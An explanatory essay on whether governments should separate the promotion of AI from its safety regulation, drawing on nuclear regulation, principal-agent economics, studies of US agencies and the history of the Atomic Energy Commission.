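# Separating the Promotion of AI from Its Safety Regulation

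## What it means to separate promotion from safety regulation

Governments that want a strong AI industry usually put a ministry in charge of building one, and several have made the same ministry responsible for the safety of the industry's products. Suppose such a ministry's testers report, a week before launch, that the best domestic model can guide a novice through hacking a hospital's network. Stopping the launch would protect the public, but it would also hurt a company the ministry has spent years helping, help its foreign rivals, and worsen the figures by which the prime minister judges the minister. The debate about separating promotion from safety regulation is about whether such a ministry can credibly make that decision, and whether another body would decide better.

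The problem of one agency both promoting and regulating a technology is older than AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did both for civilian nuclear power until Congress divided it in 1974, and governments have since debated whether to separate the two roles in aviation and offshore drilling.

### Two jobs and a dual mandate

Promotion is government action meant to help an industry grow or succeed abroad. Subsidies and export advocacy are familiar forms. Promotion also includes buying a stake in a chipmaker and, as Britain's parliament has done, giving safety regulators a legal duty to have regard to economic growth. In an AI example, NIST (2026), the standards institute of the US Commerce Department, announced in August 2026 that it had joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation.

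Safety regulation means setting safety requirements for an industry, testing against them, and enforcing them. The same institute houses CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. Besides testing, regulation requires someone to decide beforehand which results are unacceptable and someone able to act on them. Many of the public bodies that examine frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) only test it, though they can easily be mistaken for regulators.

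A dual mandate is a legal or political requirement that one body both promote AI and regulate its safety. South Korea's AI law gives the country's science ministry a legal dual mandate by requiring it to promote the industry and enforce the law's safety duties. A political mandate can exist without a statute, because officials know when a prime minister expects their department to deliver AI investment, whatever safety duties its founding documents contain.

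No government can completely separate promotion from safety regulation, because its president or cabinet has a dual mandate for growth and safety. A government can choose how high up the two jobs come under one authority, and how much of the disagreement between them outsiders see before someone settles it.

### Degrees of separation

With the least separation, the same officials promote AI and regulate its safety. An official who negotiates a data-centre investment with a company also reviews that company's safety tests, and privately weighs the investment against the test results. The trade-off goes unrecorded because no second party is involved.

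A government can instead split promotion and safety testing between divisions under one head. The testers then have their own manager, and their disagreements with the promoters at least leave a written record. But the person who settles those disagreements is still responsible for both divisions' budgets and reputations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in roughly this position inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

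Structural separation means placing promotion and safety regulation in different organisations with different heads. Its mildest form is a separate agency under the same minister. How much this changes depends on which powers the minister keeps. A minister who appoints the agency's head, proposes its budget and may send it instructions can get most of what a division of the ministry would have delivered. Without the power of instruction, the minister has to argue with the agency, possibly in public.

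When the safety agency answers to a different minister from the one promoting AI, such as the minister for health or the interior, a dispute over a model goes up to the cabinet or the president, where two ministers with different stakes argue it out. The disadvantage is that the host ministry may know and care little about AI. An agency that its own minister neglects can end up raising as few objections as one that has suffered regulatory capture, meaning one that has come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

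An agency outside ministerial direction is the furthest removed from the promoters. Typically a statute gives its members fixed terms and the power to decide individual cases, so a minister who dislikes a decision must persuade a court or change the law. Congress followed this model when it set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work in January 1975. Politicians usually still choose such an agency's members and approve its budget.

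Practice can depart from these legal arrangements. CAISI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but Reuters relayed a report that three of its senior officials would answer to two officials at the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A body without its own statute is easy to move in this way. In June 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

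### The nuclear rule

Nuclear power is the one field in which a worldwide treaty obliges governments to separate promotion from safety regulation. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) covers land-based civil nuclear power plants. Article 7 requires each party to set national safety requirements, prohibit anyone from operating a plant without a licence, inspect the plants, and enforce the rules, including by suspending or revoking licences. Article 8(1) requires a regulatory body with enough authority, competence, money and people to do this. Article 8(2) requires each party to take "appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any other body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy".

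The treaty's wording separates functions without specifying an organisational form, so a government can argue that a regulator inside a promoting ministry complies as long as the ministry leaves its decisions alone. The wording is also broader than the usual call to separate regulation from promotion, because "utilization" covers users of the technology. A state electricity company that runs reactors is therefore as unsuitable a place for the regulator as a ministry that subsidises them. The treaty does not apply to AI, but the same reasoning would count against putting the testers in a department that is a large customer for the models.

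The Convention also does not define "effective", and its enforcement of the rule is weak. Each party reports on its own compliance, and the other parties discuss the report at review meetings held at most three years apart. The preamble fairly calls it an "incentive Convention", since a government with a poor record can expect difficult questions from the other parties but no fine.

Most of the detail comes from the nuclear safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. These standards do not bind states in the way the treaty does. Under the agency's general safety requirements, known as GSR Part 1, governments should give the regulator legal authority, competence and resources. The regulator should also be "free from any pressures associated with political circumstances or economic conditions", and from pressure by government departments or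 the companies it licenses.

GSG-12, a 2018 IAEA guide, gives two reasons for this separation. The first is that regulators should be able to reach judgements and take enforcement action without unwarranted pressure from interests that may conflict with safety. The second is that public trust depends on whether people regard the regulator as independent of both the industry and the agencies that promote it. Because the second reason is about appearances, a ministry with both jobs cannot fully answer its critics by pointing out that its officials are honest. They may well be, but people outside the ministry have no way to check.

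Offshore oil and gas has a similar requirement to nuclear power, though only in regional law. The European Union's 2013 offshore safety directive requires member states to place safety oversight in an authority independent of economic development, licensing and revenue collection. The directive is stricter than the nuclear treaty about how the regulator is organised, but it lets countries with fewer than six normally attended installations combine these functions in one authority if they still prevent conflicts of interest. Every member state must publish an account of how it has organised the authority and why.

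### Beyond the organisation chart

A regulator can be formally separate from an industry's promoters and still do what they want. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, European Union lawmakers tried to address this problem by strengthening the bloc's existing rule on functional separation. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) sets out what a nuclear regulator needs to be independent in practice, and its requirements bind member states.

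The first requirement is freedom from direction. The regulator must neither take instructions from a promoting body nor seek them. The ban on seeking instructions matters because much influence comes from cautious officials calling the ministry to ask what it would prefer. Governments may still issue general policy guidelines, but they may not have the promoters steer the regulator's work on a particular plant.

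The directive gives the regulator a dedicated budget and responsibility for spending it. In its guide, the IAEA goes further and recommends that the parts of government that develop or promote nuclear technology should neither set nor approve the regulator's budget. It also advises against a budget that depends on fines, because an agency funded by penalties has a reason to go looking for violations.

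The directive requires the regulator to have enough qualified staff. It also requires procedures to prevent and resolve conflicts of interest, because nuclear expertise is so scarce that senior people may move between the industry and its regulators. Frontier AI very probably has the same problem, since much of the relevant experience is inside a few companies. Hiring only people with no ties to the industry would reduce the conflicts but might leave the regulator unable to understand what companies tell it. A regulator that cannot check a company's safety claims ends up accepting them, even if it is separate from the ministry. The IAEA guide treats competence as a condition of independence for this reason.

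Under the directive, the regulator is also free to publish safety information without clearance from any other body, unless publication would jeopardise an overriding interest such as security. For AI, that exception could cover much of the information the regulator would otherwise publish. A detailed account of how a model helped testers break into a network is the sort of finding the public has most reason to want, but a government may have good grounds to withhold it.

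Formal guarantees alone cannot fully secure a regulator's independence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, explains in *Being an Independent Regulator* that independence has both formal and informal elements, and that undue influence can come through finance, the choice of leaders, staff behaviour and the political cycle. The OECD also warns against sacrificing accountability for independence. The IAEA agrees that no regulator can be absolutely independent of the state that funds it, and suggests that it answer to legislative committees, courts and independent auditors. The aim is to make the regulator explain its decisions without requiring it to get approval for them first.

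### Four questions about credible enforcement

The purpose of effective separation is credible enforcement, meaning enforcement that firms and the public expect to happen even when it is costly to an industry the government favours. Enforcement affects firms' behaviour mostly through this expectation. When a company's managers decide whether to delay a launch for two more months of tests, they consider what the regulator will do if they go ahead. If they believe it will stop them, they will probably run the tests without the regulator having to act, but if they are sure it will do nothing, the written rule will have little effect on their decision.

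An expectation can't be observed directly, but four questions help to gauge it: whether the body has ever said no to a favoured firm, whether it can publish what it finds, who can overrule it, and whether it has the staff and powers to act.

A "no" need not be a ban. Forcing a company to delay or redesign a product also counts, provided the company would not have done so anyway. The company must be one the government favours, because refusing a firm already out of favour proves little when the goal of promotion did not weigh against the refusal. The absence of any refusal is harder to interpret. The regulator may be timid, companies may take it so seriously that they never bring it anything it would reject, or, if it is new, it may not have had its first hard case.

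Publication helps outsiders hold a government to account. If testers can report a dangerous result on their own authority, a minister who overrides them has to defend that decision, whereas a minister whose permission they need can avoid the argument. Whether testers actually publish matters as well as whether they have the legal right to. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

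Somebody should be able to overrule the safety regulator, or its mistakes would never be corrected. But a court that hears an appeal and gives reasons is different from a trade minister who makes a phone call. The IAEA guide lists a direct line to the highest levels of government among the ways to hold a regulator accountable, while critics cited by ABC News feared that CAISI's new line to the White House would let politicians alter or mute its findings. Both can be right, because a regulator can use a reporting line to explain its decisions afterwards, and politicians can use the same line to give it instructions beforehand. An organisation chart does not show how the line is used.

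A safety regulator needs both expert staff and legal powers. Experts without legal powers can only ask a company to wait. If a ministry can ban a model but has nobody able to test it, it has to take the company's word. The licensing, inspection and suspension powers in Article 7 of the nuclear treaty are a useful standard for judging a regulator's powers, and funding is another useful measure. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News estimates is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

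These four questions test only whether a regulator's enforcement is credible. A regulator could do well on all of them and still show poor judgement by refusing reactors or AI models that were safe enough to allow.

In Britain, South Korea and the United States, the ministry that promotes AI also houses or oversees the body that tests it, but the three countries give enforcement power to different bodies.

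| Country | Who promotes | Who tests | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | DSIT | AISI, inside DSIT | Existing regulators, each under its own laws |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | The Korean AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| United States | Commerce Department | CAISI, inside the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, which issued an order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 |

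## Why one body with both jobs may neglect safety, and when it may not

Safety can suffer when one body has both jobs, even if every official is honest and works hard. The usual explanation starts with an economic model from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991). In the model, employers may pay flat salaries rather than pay for results because some jobs have several parts and employers can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, and the model shows when this would happen.

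### Rewarding the job that shows

In the model, a principal wants work done and an agent does it. The principal could be a prime minister, and the agent a ministry that divides its effort between promoting AI and regulating its safety. The prime minister can see fairly well how the promotion is going, because companies announce their decisions to build data centres. The results of safety work are much harder to see, because a year without accidents looks the same whether the ministry's testers were skilful or lucky.

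The prime minister rewards the ministry for visible promotion at a rate α (alpha). In a private firm, α would be a commission. Governments have cruder tools. According to the law professor Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), legislators can raise or cut an agency's budget, change its jurisdiction or call its head to an unpleasant hearing, and a president can remove its political appointees.

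Officials work on promotion until the reward for another hour no longer exceeds the burden. Nobody rewards them for safety work, so they do only as much as they are willing to do unrewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus. When the two jobs compete for the same hours, more promotion makes each hour of safety work more of a burden, so officials do less of it. A higher α therefore produces more promotion and less safety work.

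A prime minister who cares about both jobs should take this into account and set the reward at

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on promotion, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on safety. The Cs describe how the burden on officials grows as they do more of each job. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much safety effort each extra unit of promotion effort displaces, so the numerator is the value of more promotion minus the value of the safety work it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further if officials dislike risk (r) and the measure of promotion is noisy (σ²), because noise makes their reward depend partly on luck.

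Suppose the measure is perfect, so that the denominator equals 1. An extra hour of promotion is worth 10 but displaces half an hour of safety work. If safety work is worth 16 an hour, the lost half hour is worth 8, and the right reward for the hour of promotion is 10 − 8 = 2, a fifth of the promotion's own value. If safety work is worth 20 an hour, the right reward is zero. Above 20, the prime minister should discourage promotion, even though it is valuable in itself.

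In the extreme case, officials find the two jobs equally tiring, and every hour they spend on one is an hour less for the other. Any reward for promotion then draws all their effort away from safety. If safety work is essential, the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, because homeowners can see when the work is finished but not how carefully it was done behind the walls.

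A government could follow this advice by no longer rewarding its AI ministry for investment, but it would probably struggle to keep this up, because voters reward the prime minister for investment too. The model also offers another remedy, which is the simplest form of the economic argument for separation. Holmstrom and Milgrom let the principal divide many small tasks between two identical agents. They found that each task should have only one agent responsible for it, and that one agent should take the tasks that are hard to measure and the other the tasks that are easy to measure. The principal can then reward results on the easily measured tasks without drawing effort away from the others.

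The remedy works only if the jobs can be separated, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some cannot. A factory cannot assign speed to one worker and care to another when both go into the same product. The remedy also requires that the jobs compete. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, the second term in the top line is added instead of subtracted, and rewarding promotion also produces more safety. For example, an engineer who helps a hospital adopt an AI system may learn things about its failures that a tester would want to know. Much of the disagreement about separation is over whether promoting AI and testing it compete or help each other.

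Biber applies the model to government and concludes that agencies will do too little about goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with easily measured ones. He argues that this neglect can occur without capture, and even when officials share the legislature's aims. Replacing bad officials with good ones would therefore not be enough. The model fits best when there has been no recent serious accident. After one, safety failures become very visible, and officials may expect severe punishment if another occurs.

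### One release decision in numbers

The multitask model concerns effort, but a regulator also makes decisions, and its officials can err by allowing too much or blocking too much. Suppose releasing a new AI model is worth 100 to society, an accident would cause 10,000 in harm, and the release has a probability p of causing one. The expected harm is 10,000 × p, which equals 100 when p is 1%. The regulator should therefore allow the release if p is below 1% and block it if p is higher.

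Officials with a dual mandate get credit for the full benefit but may escape blame for an accident, because it may happen after they have changed jobs or the public may blame the company. If they expect blame for only half the harm, they compare 100 with 5,000 × p and release models with a risk of up to 2%. Officials in a safety-only body have the opposite problem, because people will blame them for an accident but hardly thank them for a useful product. If they count only a tenth of the benefit, they compare 10 with 10,000 × p and block all models with a risk above 0.1%.

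| Who decides | Benefit they count | Harm they count | Release if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100 | 10,000 × p | 1% |
| Dual-mandate body | 100 | 5,000 × p | 2% |
| Safety-only body | 10 | 10,000 × p | 0.1% |

Both bodies make mistakes. When the risk is 1.5%, the dual-mandate body releases a model whose expected harm of 150 exceeds its benefit by 50. The safety-only body blocks a model with a risk of 0.5%, even though the model's benefit exceeds its expected harm by 50.

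Which body does more damage depends on the models companies submit. Suppose that of ten models, nine carry a risk of 0.5% and one a risk of 1.5%. The dual-mandate body releases all ten, and its one mistake causes a loss of 50. The safety-only body blocks all ten, and its nine mistakes cause a loss of 450. If nine models carry the higher risk instead, the dual-mandate body causes the loss of 450 and the safety-only body the loss of 50. So two people can accept the same arithmetic and still want different regulators, because one thinks most frontier models are safe enough and the other doesn't.

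Splitting a dual-mandate body does not by itself produce the right threshold. If the new safety agency makes the final decision, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.1%, which is too low. If the agency only advises a minister who still expects half the blame, the threshold returns to 2%. Whether the split works depends on who weighs benefit against harm afterwards, and on whether that person has reason to count both in full.

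Publishing warnings can supply some of that reason. A minister who overrides a public warning might expect nine-tenths of the blame for an accident, and would then release only models with a risk below about 1.1%. Legislators can also tell the safety agency to count benefits itself. Biber notes that American law requires the Food and Drug Administration both to keep unsafe drugs off the market and to review new ones promptly. A regulator can thus have a duty to consider a product's value to patients without having a duty to help its maker.

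### Two advocates or one neutral expert

In the example everyone knows p, but in practice somebody has to estimate it from evidence that takes effort to find. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two investigators with opposed interests may find more evidence than a single neutral one.

Their argument applies to a decision-maker choosing between two opposed policies, with a middle course as the default. For an AI model, the opposed policies might be releasing it to everyone and blocking it, and the default might be releasing it to a small group of approved users. The decision-maker cannot see how hard an investigator has searched and can base rewards only on the final decision.

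Suppose one neutral investigator has to look for evidence on both sides and finds strong evidence that the model is useful. Further searching might turn up equally strong evidence that it is dangerous. The two findings would cancel out, and the decision-maker would take the middle course, just as if the investigator had found nothing. Rewarding the investigator for that outcome would therefore also reward idleness. But if the investigator is rewarded only when the decision departs from the middle course, an investigator who reports the second finding loses the reward for the first. So the investigator has a reason to stop searching early or to hide what the second search found.

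Two advocates avoid this problem because one earns a reward if the decision favours release and the other if it favours blocking, so each gains by finding evidence for its side. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, found that partisan investigators also cost less to hire than impartial ones when contracts pay for the information itself.

Advocates have their own reasons to hide evidence, but the arrangement still works if the other side has the staff and access to find it. If a large AI ministry argued against a dozen testers who see a model a week before its launch, a prime minister would hear a much more thorough case for release than against it. The argument also depends on somebody above the advocates making the decision, so it supports a safety agency that investigates and argues independently, but not one that has the final say.

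Separation may also help officials resist political pressure that comes mostly from one side, the problem that the law scholar Rachel Barkow starts from in *Insulating Agencies* (2010). A few AI companies have a great deal at stake in a release decision and can pay people to argue about it full-time, while the people an accident might hurt are scattered and mostly unaware of the decision. Officials with a dual mandate can yield to this pressure more easily because they can truthfully say that helping the industry is part of their job. Separation removes that justification, but the companies can still lobby the new agency. Barkow therefore looks beyond formal independence from the president and identifies five other design factors, largely overlooked by legal scholars, that can offset one-sided influence.

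### Remedies short of a split

Biber expects splitting an agency with conflicting goals to be of limited use, although it is the remedy economists and political scientists most often recommend. In his example, separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same public land would constantly interfere with each other. Congress would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would face the same conflict as the original one.

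Legislators can instead take a decision back from the agency's conflicted officials. The Wilderness Act of 1964 reserved to Congress the power to designate wilderness areas, partly because some members suspected that the US Forest Service cared too much about timber to protect wild land. The equivalent for AI would be a statute that itself prohibits releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. But writing such statutes takes up legislators' time, and a statute written for current models may not suit later ones.

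A legislature can also force an agency to study the goal it neglects. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. By 2002, agencies were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Some agencies may discover easy ways to do less harm, but others may only write better statements without changing what they do.

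Biber's remaining options use a second agency as a check on the first. In the "agency as lobbyist" model, the second agency comments on decisions, and the first may ignore the comments but suffers some political damage if it does. In the "agency as regulator" model, the second agency can block decisions. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has roughly this power over federal projects that threaten endangered species, and private groups can go to court to enforce the law. Stronger checks are more likely to change what the first agency does, but they bring more litigation and delay. A government could use either model for AI by leaving most testing with the promoting ministry and giving an outside body the right to comment on a release or to block it.

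### What a split can lose

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics wanted to take bank supervision away from the US Federal Reserve, which also sets interest rates. They argued that the Fed might go easy on struggling banks to hide the effects of its own mistakes. Its chair, Ben Bernanke, and a former chair, Paul Volcker, replied that supervising banks gave the Fed knowledge it needed to set interest rates and to lend in emergencies. Congress left supervision with the Fed and created a vice chair to give that work more weight. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017), a book on American regulators with several missions, opens with this dispute.

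Carrigan, a public policy scholar, distinguishes an agency's goals from the tasks that serve them. Two goals can conflict even when their tasks support each other. Promoting AI and restraining it are in tension, but both jobs require officials to understand how companies train models and who will use them. Separate bodies may each have to learn this, or compete for the few people who already know it. Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that competing missions harm an agency's performance, but that one agency can still do better than two when the tasks need coordination.

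A single ministry can also settle trade-offs faster. If a test goes badly, its head can ask the company to fix the fault, postpone the investment announcement and assign engineers to help, all in one afternoon. Two agencies might spend weeks on the same dispute before sending it to the cabinet. Speed matters a lot when a company releases new models every few months, but when a dispute is settled inside one ministry, outsiders never hear the objections.

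A separate safety agency may also be weak. It has no grants or contracts to offer, the industry resents it, and the public tends to forget it between accidents. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the same financial crisis, has a single mission and funding outside the usual budget process. Even so, as a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's book describes, members of Congress kept trying to change or abolish it, and in 2017 Congress cancelled its rule on arbitration. Cato, a libertarian think tank, sees the bureau's independence as part of the problem, but the bureau's supporters could conclude from the same events that separating an agency from other missions does not protect it from politicians.

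The opposite danger is that a safety agency blocks too much, as in the numerical example. Critics have long accused the NRC of this. An agency is unlikely to be too weak and too strict towards the same company at the same time, so opponents of separation need to say which they expect. Which is more likely probably depends on the agency's powers. An agency that can only advise is easy to ignore, while one that must approve every product can do harm just by being slow.

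### A comparison of 144 American agencies

Reasoning alone can't settle these arguments, and most of the evidence consists of histories of single agencies. But in the 2012 dissertation behind his book, Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to government programmes from 2002 to 2008. He matched 1,062 programmes to the agencies that ran them. For each agency, he averaged the part of the scores that measured whether programmes achieved their goals, giving larger programmes more weight.

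Carrigan counted an agency as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one non-regulatory one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 38 multiple-purpose regulators averaged 47.9, the 95 agencies that did not regulate averaged 56.2, and the 11 that only regulated averaged 63.3. Multiple-purpose regulators scored about 15% lower than the non-regulators and 24% lower than the pure regulators. (The Cato review gives 17% and 32% because it states how much higher the other groups scored.) The gap between the 38 and all the other agencies was 9 points. It was about 9.5 points when Carrigan allowed for agencies' budgets and political leanings, and also when he allowed for their budgets and the departments they belonged to.

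Political leanings mattered because the scores came from the George W. Bush administration, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored higher. A difference in reputation as large as the one between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with a difference of about 11 points, more than the effect of combining missions.

The finding that fits the multitask argument least well is that the agencies did not sacrifice regulation to their other work. Their regulatory programmes scored 49.0 on average and their other programmes 48.2, which is practically the same. If officials were neglecting regulation because it is harder to measure than their more visible work, the other programmes should have scored clearly higher. Carrigan found some support for a different explanation, that mixed missions confuse people. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at the multiple-purpose regulators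 strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at the other agencies. This difference accounted for part of the gap in scores between the two groups but left most of it unexplained.

However, the scores may be a poor way to detect the neglect that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Their model predicts neglect of work that nobody can measure, but the scores record progress towards goals that officials could state and measure. A regulator that set itself easy goals and inspected little could score well until an accident happened.

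The comparison also cannot show that combining missions caused the low scores. Carrigan had only one average score for each agency, so he could not track how an agency's score changed after a merger or split. Congress may tend to give several missions to agencies in fields that are hard to manage, in which case they would have scored badly under any structure. He argues that if politicians had broken up the worst agencies, the remaining ones would look better than they should, and the true effect would be larger than his estimate. This addresses the possibility that poor performance leads to reorganisation, but it does not rule out the difficulty of the field as the cause. The group of pure regulators is also very small, and "another kind" of programme could be research or grants with no promotional purpose.

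*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a later study by Carrigan, is more relevant to promotion. It finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. When an agency has to support and restrain the same target, its staff become unsure of its priorities. An AI ministry would have this problem if it subsidised a company and also tested its models, but not if it regulated AI companies and gave grants to schools. Either ministry would count as a multiple-purpose regulator in the earlier comparison.

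Carrigan does not conclude that governments should split every agency with conflicting missions. After studying offshore drilling, he concluded that such conflicts alone did not explain the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

### What each side expects the cases to show

If the argument for separation is right, we would expect regulators with both jobs to rarely refuse a favoured firm before an accident forces them to. Their safety staff would lose internal disputes over money and deadlines, and outsiders would learn about those disputes late or through leaks. After a split, refusals and published warnings would become more common even if the technology and the companies stayed the same.

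Opponents of separation expect a split to change less than supporters do, because politicians who want growth can still press for it through the new agency's appointments and budget. Where the new agency has real power, they expect longer delays without a matching gain in safety. They also expect a body with both jobs to act firmly against a favoured firm sometimes, when the body's leaders believe they will be blamed for a disaster.

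Governments often split a regulator soon after a disaster, when the public is angry and companies are already being more careful. If safety then improves, either the split or the disaster may be the cause. Splits that no disaster prompted are therefore more informative. For example, Congress divided the AEC in 1974 after years of complaints about its safety work, but before any major accident at an American commercial reactor.

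## The US Atomic Energy Commission and its division in 1974

When Congress created the AEC in 1946, there was no nuclear industry to promote or regulate. The Atomic Energy Act of that year put five civilian commissioners in charge of a government monopoly on nuclear technology. Their priority was weapons, and private companies could not use the technology commercially.

Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. The AEC now had to encourage companies to build reactors and write rules to protect the public from radiation. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, Walker (2000), who was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, says the agency had three roles from then on: making weapons, promoting private nuclear power, and protecting people from its hazards. He considers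 these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

American leaders were in a hurry to develop nuclear power mainly because they feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Forecasts in the early 1950s showed no immediate need for reactors to generate electricity. Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that could draw energy-poor countries towards the Soviet side. Power companies were less eager, because reactors were expensive and quick profits unlikely. So in January 1955 the AEC offered them research in its laboratories, subsidies for their own research, and seven years' use of government fuel without the usual charge.

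The AEC wrote its safety rules with these hesitant companies in mind. Its officials knew that one bad accident could ruin the industry, but they also worried that strict rules would stop companies from investing. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology at birth.

Congress supervised the agency through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of senators and representatives, which the AEC had to keep "fully and currently informed". The committee mostly wanted more reactors built sooner. In 1956 two of its Democratic members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed requiring the AEC to build six pilot plants itself. Their bill failed narrowly. The commissioners wanted private companies to build the reactors, and were under pressure to show that companies were doing so. In the terms of the multitask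 model, the AEC's principal strongly rewarded building reactors, the task it could observe.

### The Fermi permit of 1956

In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later called Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, a type meant to produce more fuel than it consumes. Engineers had far less experience with fast breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The application was also the first under the AEC's new subsidy programme.

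The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. It could issue a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that a plant would be safe, then settle the remaining questions before issuing an operating licence. The regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed each application before the commissioners decided on it.

The advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They also doubted that the company could answer their questions on schedule. The regulatory staff were more optimistic because the company had agreed to do further tests. On August 2, the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray opposed. They added the word "conditional" to show that the company still had to resolve the doubts.

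The chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told a congressional hearing in June that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC was still reviewing the application. He attended, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). Congress learned of the advisers' report only because Murray mentioned it while arguing for more research money. The AEC then offered the Joint Committee a copy on condition that it stay confidential, but the committee refused the offer. When the governor of Michigan asked for a copy, the AEC turned him down.

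Explaining the majority's decision, Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, and that getting that assurance might take time. But waiting, he said, "might delay a very important program". Officials rarely say so plainly that they relaxed a safety test for the sake of promotion. Still, Vance also thought the chances of resolving the safety questions were very good. The advisers had said that evidence was missing, not that the reactor was dangerous, and the company could not run it without a second licence.

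Labour unions challenged the permit in court, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the AEC. In October 1966, three years after the reactor started up, a metal plate came loose inside it and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't really vindicate either side. The advisers were right that people did not understand this reactor well enough, but the designers had added the plate late on as a safety measure, and a longer review might have approved it too.

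After the permit, the Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against a split for the time being, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Anderson instead proposed establishing the advisory committee by law, publishing its reports on licence applications, and holding public hearings on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three reforms and accepted them in 1957 only because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

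### The accident study and its unpublished update

Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, which companies thought too little for a serious accident. A General Electric manager told the Joint Committee that his company would stop work on a plant it was building unless the government provided cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised up to $500 million more per accident. Walker writes that the law served as a safety measure because it protected victims, but that its motive was largely promotional.

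While Congress was considering the bill, the AEC published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of what a major reactor accident could do. In the worst case, an accident at a reactor about 30 miles from a large city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The property damage alone was twelve and a half times the $560 million of insurance that the new law made available. Experts consulted for the study put the yearly chance of a major accident at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor. That range was too wide for anyone to judge from the study whether the risk was acceptable.

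By 1964 companies were planning much larger reactors, and the Joint Committee would soon have to consider renewing the insurance law. Brookhaven redid the calculations for the AEC, and the worst cases now reached about 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the results. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in 1965 that the damage could be substantially greater than in the 1957 study, but he gave no figures. The AEC released the working papers only in 1973, after opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue for them.

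This episode proves that the AEC concealed the new numbers, but it does not prove that the reactors were unsafe. The worst cases in both studies assumed that the safety systems failed, and neither could establish how likely that was. Scientific caution is probably not the whole explanation for the concealment. An official might honestly have thought that the new numbers would frighten people without informing them, but the AEC had published equally hypothetical numbers in 1957, when they helped to show why the industry needed public insurance. By 1965 the new numbers would mainly have helped opponents of nuclear plants.

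### Separate staff under the same commissioners

In 1961 the AEC separated regulation from promotion inside the agency. Until then, the regulatory staff had reported to the general manager, who also ran the reactor development programme. The commissioners put these staff under a director of regulation, Harold Price, who reported directly to the commission. William Berman and Lee Hydeman, two lawyers at the University of Michigan, proposed a separate regulatory agency the same year, but the country had only a handful of commercial reactors, and few people in government thought one necessary.

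The new arrangement gave the regulators their own manager, and they sometimes said no. In 1964 they concluded that Bodega Head, a California site near the San Andreas fault, was unsuitable for a reactor, even though the outside advisers thought a plant could operate there safely. Local protests had a lot to do with the utility's decision to withdraw, but in this case the AEC's staff were stricter than the advisers, who had no duty to promote nuclear power.

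The reorganisation did not settle the matter, partly because the same five commissioners still made the final decisions on both promotion and regulation. Seaborg, who became chairman in 1961, was one of the country's best-known advocates of nuclear power and once said that, compared with coal, it "comes out looking like Mr. Clean".

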